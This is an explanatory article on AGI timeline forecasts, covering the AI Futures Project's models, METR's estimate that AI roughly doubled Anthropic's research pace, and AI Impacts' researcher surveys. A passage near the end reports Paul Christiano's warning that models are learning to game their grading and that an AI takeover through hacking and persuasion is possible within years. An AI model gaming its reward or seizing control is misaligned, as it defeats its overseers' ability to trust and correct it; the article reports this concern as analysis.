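The method still works if staff exaggerate consistently. If Anthropic's employees always report three times their true gain, then the 4x (a gain of 3) is really 2x (a gain of 1), but the doubling time is unaffected. The AC then arrives in November 2027, as in the fourth row of the table. Exaggeration that grows over time would be a bigger problem, because it would make the doubling time look shorter than it is. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who have the impression that uplift is growing more slowly than the surveys suggest. The central date of May 2028 therefore depends on the impressions of a few well-informed people as well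 as on data.

A reader of the August post raised a different problem, which is that even a very large speed-up doesn't show that a company could do without its programmers. If AI makes a team 20 times as fast, people may still be doing the last 5% of the work. If AI can't do that 5%, a company that fired its engineers would finish nothing. The full version of the model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so that AI eventually does every task. The authors think it unrealistic that some important coding tasks would always need people. They are probably right in the long run, but we can't tell from today's uplift figures how long the last few percent will take.

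### Revenue, and how the methods combine

The group's third method fits an exponential curve that links the leading AI developer's yearly revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which now rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it had just built an AC, then use these trends to get the date.

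As an illustration, suppose the threshold is an invented $1 trillion in yearly revenue and the starting point is $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in August. If revenue grows tenfold each year, it reaches the threshold in 14 months. The authors expect growth to slow, and their median is five to seven times a year. At five times a year, revenue reaches $1 trillion in 20 months. If the right threshold is $10 trillion, that growth rate takes 38 months.

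Revenue depends less on impressions than uplift does, because companies report it, but it measures what AI can do less directly. A company can earn more without building a better model, by giving paying customers a larger share of its computers or by raising its margins. Nobody has a good way of knowing what the first company with an AC will earn.

Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, giving uplift the most, and the model combines them. Kokotajlo's three dates were nearly the same, which he took as some reason for confidence. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same person guessed the inputs for each method, and all three rely on the same projection of how fast computing power and algorithms will improve. If that projection is too fast, all three dates are too early. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that fit their existing views.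 They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland did see the simple model's output before he set his uplift inputs.

After adjusting the model's output by judgment, the three authors gave these dates for an AC in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
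| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple model's May 2028, mainly because in the full model uplift grows faster as automation advances and AI speeds up the research that improves it. Lifland moves his date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He has some evidence for this adjustment, because in 2025 he set his median for a similar milestone at 2030 when the group's model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer. Halstead found the model too confident and cut its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%.

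Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model and evidence, but their forecasts differ by more than two years. When a reader pointed out that the forecasts weren't converging as the dates came closer, Lifland agreed that "the situation is somewhat concerning".

### From automated programming to AGI

An AC would not be AGI. It would write all the code, but people would still decide which experiments to run, and each experiment would still need computing time. The model therefore also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. As AI gets better at this, a company learns more from the same amount of computing, builds a better AI sooner and uses it to choose the next experiments. This recursive self-improvement is why the model gives a short interval between the AC and TED-AI.

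The time from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) is largely a matter of judgment. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. In August the group lengthened the model's estimates after noticing that companies in the model benefited from each new algorithm at once, when in practice they have to train a new AI to use it. Halstead added his own limits to the simulations. Some runs can't take longer than two, five or ten years, because AI would also speed up the design and production of chips, and a quarter of them can't take less than six months, because real research has steps that a simple model leaves out.

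The evidence for this part of the forecast is thinner than for the AC. Programmers have used AI tools for years and can report how much they help, whereas tests of research taste have only begun to appear. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but only on tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster can expect an early AC and a late AGI. One commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the LessWrong version of the group's April post, gave an earlier date than Lifland for the AC and a later one for TED-AI.

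### How the medians have moved

The group became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how AI might take over programming at the start of 2027 and become superintelligent before the end of that year. Lifland explained on a podcast that these dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his single most likely year. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of co-author Scott Alexander, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that progress would be slower.

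| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | AGI for Kokotajlo; for Lifland a "superhuman coder", somewhat stronger than an AC |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | AC |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | AC |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | AC |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, a stronger milestone than an AC |

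*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, introduced a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding. The dates moved because the method of extrapolation changed, not because progress had suddenly slowed.

The move back to earlier dates in April had more to do with events. METR had revised its task suite and tested newer models, and the horizon was doubling faster than the AI Futures Project had assumed. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research sooner than it did. Both men moved their AC dates about a year and a half earlier, and their TED-AI dates by a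 similar amount.

Between December and August, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median forecast about two years earlier. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a median that can move two years in eight months is not precise to within a year. The forecasters' wide ranges also imply this.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each prediction with what happened. In February they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August their estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them.

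The results for 2025 varied a lot:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Highest valuation of an AI company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Substantial from the start | Around the scenario's starting level by the end of 2025 |

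The scenario begins in April 2025 and has an AC 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028. The date also depends on how the pace is averaged. In February the authors got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but a median of 84% over individual predictions. The AC would arrive 11 months later at 58% than at 84%. These calculations stretch the scenario evenly, but the authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. When they allowed for this in February, the start of the takeoff moved from late 2027 to mid-2028.

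The grade for time horizons depends on whether progress is compared with the group's 2025 model or with the curve the group showed the public, which didn't represent the model. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the public curve. An outside critic had already pointed out the mismatch. The group agreed, apologized, dropped one of its arguments for faster-than-exponential growth and paid the critic a $500 bounty. It deserves credit for that, but many readers had seen the wrong curve by then.

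Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, made a more serious criticism of the grading. Uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction, which are less direct measures of what AI can do in practice. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of the leading AI companies had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the group's August model relies most on uplift, which was among the scenario's worst predictions. The authors say they had overestimated uplift in early 2025, so the scenario started from too high a level. That makes the low figure weaker evidence of slow progress, but it also shows how badly even close observers can misjudge current uplift.

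The story was more accurate about the general direction of events. Its section on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", which was about right. In its section on mid-2026, China merges its AI companies' work into a national project, but the authors found no sign of this. They consider the public's awareness of AI their biggest numerical error, but this error hardly matters for the dates because public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster.

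### The forecast of November 2026

On 10 November the group moved its dates sharply earlier, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) instead of an AC. A company has an SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Every author thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. This is the closest any worked-out forecast comes to predicting AGI in about a year, and some of the authors still think that is less likely than not.

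They used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the reported speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the extra uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

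The method in the last row is the closest to the one the group had preferred in August, and it gives the latest date. The full model gives the earliest date, but only when restricted to runs that match the group's estimate that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under the August model, the chance of reaching that speed by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. The restriction therefore discards more than 96% of the runs, and because the model's forecast was so far off, the remaining runs may be wrong about the future as well. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes, though they doubted that any mistake would overturn the main result. The forecast error is evidence against their decision in December 2025 to lower their estimate of how much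 AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

Some sympathetic readers thought the group had gone too far. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little under 50% and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*). Mowshowitz also thought much of the change was overdue, because the companies had been describing their faster pace for months. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast later that month, Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20% (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

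The best criticism concerns the step from an SAR to TED-AI. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that research at Anthropic has sped up, but points out that this is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI late often think the obstacles lie elsewhere, for example in collecting data from fields where an AI can't run experiments on a computer. An AI could become the best AI researcher in the world and still lack good data on how to manage a factory or treat a patient over several years. In the group's model, superhuman research soon overcomes such obstacles. That may be true, but METR's findings don't test it, and nothing between October and November gave doubters a new reason to believe it.

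Like the August forecasts, this one assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The November post also calls for an industry-wide pause, which would make that assumption false. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay TED-AI beyond 2027, the forecast probability of 35–65% falls to about 25–45%.

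## The evidence of November 2026 that AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates in November because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had come out five days earlier. If the speed-up METR found at Anthropic keeps growing, forecasts that assume progress will continue at past rates will give dates that are too late. But Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress showed no significant speed-up.

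### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, working the hours of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended heavily on data that Anthropic supplied.

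The main published evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, with other choices of method | 1.1x to 2.9x |
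| With models from all developers | 1.4x |

At 1.9x its earlier pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. All these figures concern "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade automatically. METR is unsure how closely the figures track ability in messier work.

The result is a ratio of two rates, so an error in the older rate matters as much as an error in the newer one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's score rose 15 points in the past year and 8 points per year before that, making recent progress 1.9 times as fast. If Anthropic had tested its older models badly and the true earlier rate was 11 points per year, recent progress would be only 1.4 times as fast. METR offers an explanation of this kind for the lower figure in the last row, and also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers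 do. Recent progress is also hard to measure because the newest models already get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks.

The scores of internal models don't fit steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos. The scores of released models fit both that pattern and an acceleration, so anyone who looked only at them could reasonably have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says newer internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9x.

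METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the finished models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 means that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure the AI Futures Project used. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

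According to METR, AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon do so.

### Evidence that readers can't check

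Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect information that could help other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team partly disagreed. Readers can therefore see the AECI trend but have to rely on METR's account of the rest.

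METR has some reasons to go easy on Anthropic. It needs companies to keep giving it access, and one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company had asked too few of its staff and framed the questions poorly.

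Anthropic had incentives both to overstate and to understate the speedup. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose product speeds up its own research. But a doubling of the pace is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in a private version of the same document, called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in it. If Anthropic shaded its public claim, it therefore understated the speedup.

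METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why faster research could compound

Better AI makes AI researchers faster, and faster researchers build better AI sooner. Suppose that AGI is 14 years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025 (an invented figure). The date then depends on the pace from the start of 2027:

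| Pace, relative to 2024 and 2025 | Time needed | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 years | End of 2040 |
| 1.4x throughout | 10 years | End of 2036 |
| 2x throughout | 7 years | End of 2033 |
| 2x in 2027, then doubling every year | 3 years | End of 2029 |

If progress compounds as in the last row, a forecaster who extends the old rate would predict a date eleven years too late. METR's figures support a pace roughly like those in the middle two rows. They show that the pace rose between two periods, but they can't establish compounding, which would require it to keep rising.

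Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress requires making the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra estimates that they have to improve two to three times as fast, allowing for doubt about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If their labor and this compute matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor.

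Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. The human staff is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now multiplies research labor about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. A multiplier that reached ten so quickly could soon be far larger, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

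Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, which is close to her estimate but only weak support for it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI tools made them a median of three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The extra tasks they finish may be less useful.

The amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce gives a lower estimate. In the second quarter of 2026 they were merging eight times as much per day as before AI agents, though Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, worked out what it implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

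researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a formula for turning researcher uplift into faster research:

research speed = (labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

An uplift of 2.5 then makes research about 1.65 times as fast. If better algorithms account for half of all progress, models improve only about 1.3 times as fast, which is the low end of METR's range.

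The two estimates don't necessarily conflict. Kwa's covers only help with coding, and only up to June, when code output was still rising steeply, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026. AI was probably helping more by October. But the lines of code aren't independent evidence that progress has doubled, and they fall far short of showing Cotra's tenfold uplift.

### What could stop the compounding

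AI can multiply research labor quickly, but experiments need chips. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labor with the same chips makes research 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor makes it 12.6 times as fast. A shortage of chips therefore weakens the feedback without stopping it. But this result depends partly on the formula's assumption that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If every promising idea needs a large training run before anyone can tell whether it works, the extra researchers, human or AI, will spend their time waiting for chips.

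Anthropic's code output is some evidence against an equally strict limit within the researchers' own work. If coding had been useless without a matching amount of other work, and each had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Kwa concedes that some of the extra code may be padding, or tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. In an earlier METR trial, programmers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. The rise in code output also doesn't show whether labor can replace chips, because it only bears on the balance between coding and other human work.

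Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that chips already explain more of the speed-up than METR's 80% figure suggests. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for experiments. If AI made the researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them proportionally more computing power for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labor alone makes research 46% faster, while doubling both labor and experiment compute makes it 100% faster. After counting the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

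Some of this is a matter of accounting, because Anthropic might not have wanted the extra chips without AI's help. But the distinction between AI labor and chips matters for what happens next, because AI labor can grow as fast as models improve, whereas chips have to be manufactured. In July, Kwa wrote that compute was tripling every year, which by itself makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year in Greenblatt's formula. Growth in compute is therefore speeding up research now, but compute would become the limit if its growth slowed while AI kept improving. Anyone who argues that the speedup will compound has to explain why this won't happen soon.

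Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. This finding is important if true, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so outsiders can't check it.

Human judgment, including the research taste that the AI Futures Project tracks in its model, is another possible limit. Anthropic said in April, in a statement quoted by Kwa, that the speed-up was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than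 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI models' research judgment is improving. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, may not help as much with judgment as it did with coding. It works best when a computer can check each answer immediately, and nobody can tell immediately whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. We can't assume that poor judgment will hold research back for decades, or that models will overcome it by next year.

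### Who changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project made the largest documented change, moving its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The report surprised people close to METR too. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal automation figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

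Mowshowitz changed his forecast little in November because he had already made his big changes. Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report, so how much forecasters changed their views in November depended partly on how closely they had been following the companies' own figures.

Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence usually means something more capable than AGI, so if Patel uses the word in that sense, his forecast implies AGI by 2030 too. On 19 November, the news site Defense One ran a story by Croxton with the quote "I was seriously wrong" in its headline. The quote shows that at least one expert had changed their forecast, but not by how much.

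Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave the starkest warning, though it was about an AI takeover rather than the arrival of AGI. Forbes Australia's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026) quotes him as saying in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Mowshowitz reports that, in an interview with Patel, Christiano thought a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The two forecasts are compatible, since a takeover could be possible within a year but much more likely over three.

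Neither is a forecast of AGI, because an AI might take control by being very good at hacking and persuasion while still unable to do many ordinary jobs, and AGI could also arrive without any takeover. So Christiano's three years doesn't belong in a list of AGI dates with Patel's 2030. "High risk" also doesn't give a median date, because someone might call a 20% chance of a takeover high.

These revisions also aren't independent evidence. Most of these forecasters were reacting to one report that lacked most of its best evidence, and some read each other's drafts. Cotra, for example, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. If the true speedup at Anthropic is nearer 1.3x than 2x, many of the dates will have to move later together.

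### Google DeepMind's contrary measurement

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI was writing most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to extra computing power and organizational investment.

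A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark, in an interview published on 29 November, was not a measurement, and Google was releasing models quickly at the time and had reason to promote them.

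The remark and the October report can both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to contribute a great deal just to keep progress at its old rate, and the index might have flattened without it. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding up progress. Google's systems may also have improved between the period the October report covered and the interview.

The two companies' findings are compatible as well, because a company can automate most of its code without getting much faster. Suppose AI doubles the speed of coding at Google and coding takes half of a researcher's time. Kwa's method then implies that each researcher gets 1.4 times as much done. Greenblatt's formula implies that research goes 1.2 times as fast, and if better algorithms account for half of all progress, the models improve about 1.1 times as fast. Nobody would reliably detect a change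 that small on a capability index. The confidence interval for METR's Anthropic estimate is much wider than that, from 1.5x to 2.8x.

The 88% doesn't show how much AI helps, either. A person who approves a finished change after a one-minute look and a person who spends all day fixing one might both count as steering or contributing. Google could still be saving a lot of labor if many changes need only a quick look, but if most need a day of fixing, people are still doing much of the work even though AI is writing the code.

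Anthropic may also have sped up more than Google. Its internal models may be better at research, or its staff may hand more of their work to them. A larger speedup at Anthropic would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4x when it included models from all developers. The difference could also come from the measurements, since each company uses its own index. Outsiders have examined the trend only at Anthropic, using only data that the company supplied.

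The date of the first AGI depends mostly on the fastest company, so steady progress at Google wouldn't delay an AGI built at Anthropic. But Google's result counts against the idea that research speeds up automatically once AI writes most of the code. Forecasts of AGI in 2027 depend on the acceleration at Anthropic being real and continuing after AI has taken over the coding, when the remaining work is mostly experiments and judgment.

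## Surveys of AI researchers and their mid-century medians

The mid-century dates are older than any of this evidence about AI speeding up research. They come mainly from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. Its most quoted result, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, comes from researchers' answers in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

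An older poll supports the early end of the usual range of 2040 to 2060. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050, rising to a 90% chance by 2075. But they defined the term as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts uses the same term for something much harder, since its definition covers every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mistakenly gives the older definition alongside AI Impacts' results.

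### Who takes part

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), about 20,000 people. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had covered only two of the conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organizers described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and sent $50 each to about 2,000 people to get more of them to answer. 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those contacted.

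The survey takes about 15 minutes, so the organizers give each person a random selection of the questions to cover more topics. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), which is about occupations instead of tasks.

Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Apart from their definitions, the questions differed in two ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". And before respondents gave a date for FAOL, they had to estimate when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last that AI would be able to replace.

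### The results since 2016

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so researchers in 2022 expected a shorter wait than those in 2016. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, and small changes to the code and data later moved it to 2060. Respondents to a separate 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues also gave HLMI even odds of arriving by 2060.

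Over the next fourteen months, the date for even odds of HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found no sign that the four extra venues had much effect on opinion, so the most likely cause is events between the surveys, including the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Yet across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the date for even odds moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. But the time to HLMI had shrunk by over a third, and the same proportional cut would take about three years off a task eight years away. Researchers don't seem to work out a date for HLMI from their views on what AI will be able to do along the way.

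The answers for individual tasks also conflict with the HLMI date. In 2023 researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, 27 years away. That is three years after the date by which they gave machines even odds of doing every task better than people. Such a problem was solved with AI's help after three years.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and was still preparing the results in 2025, but has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that expectations moved earlier again. A newspaper that gives 2047 as what AI researchers now believe is quoting three-year-old answers from an earlier round. Even the newer answers came before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

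### From three answers to one date

To calculate the 2047 date, the organizers first collect three forecasts from each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. Half the respondents are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half are given periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimate the probability that it will arrive within each.

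Grace and colleagues then turn each person's three points into a smooth curve, using the gamma distribution:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

F(t) is the chance that HLMI arrives within t years. The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. A computer looks for the k and θ that minimize the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three points.

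The median answers in 2023 were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A curve with k at about 1.5 and θ at about 17 fits someone with these answers well, since it reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. Other people's answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. The software developer Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data and found a respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98% (Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). But when he used curves that pass through all three points exactly, the combined forecast was almost the same.

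The last step is to average everyone's curves:

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year in which A(t) reaches 50%. Averaging the respondents' years instead would not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 years.

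Averaging probabilities avoids that problem but gives the curve a long tail. The average HLMI curve takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%. The FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a sizable minority gave FAOL little chance even over several centuries, which keeps the average below 80% however confident the other respondents are. This can happen even if almost no one expected FAOL to arrive in the 29th century. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found two clusters of FAOL forecasts, one near 0% and the other near 100%.

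The median is an alternative to the average. For each year, it is the probability that half of the respondents' curves exceed. Adamczewski used it to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, giving the two questions equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
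| HLMI and FAOL together, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 is from Adamczewski's recalculation and differs slightly from the published 2116.

Almost all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from including FAOL, because taking medians barely changes the 50% date for either question on its own. Adamczewski argues for including FAOL because the two questions are about nearly the same event and people who see two dates tend to quote the one they like. In a small check of 20 articles that cited the survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the questions. One of those gave both dates, and six gave only the HLMI date, which is the well-known mid-century one and the earlier of the two.

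The 2073 date is still uncertain. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was better than the average, and only moderate confidence in combining the questions. If respondents understood FAOL as a different event, including it makes the result harder to interpret. He would rather people quoted a range, such as 2048 to 2103, than a single year.

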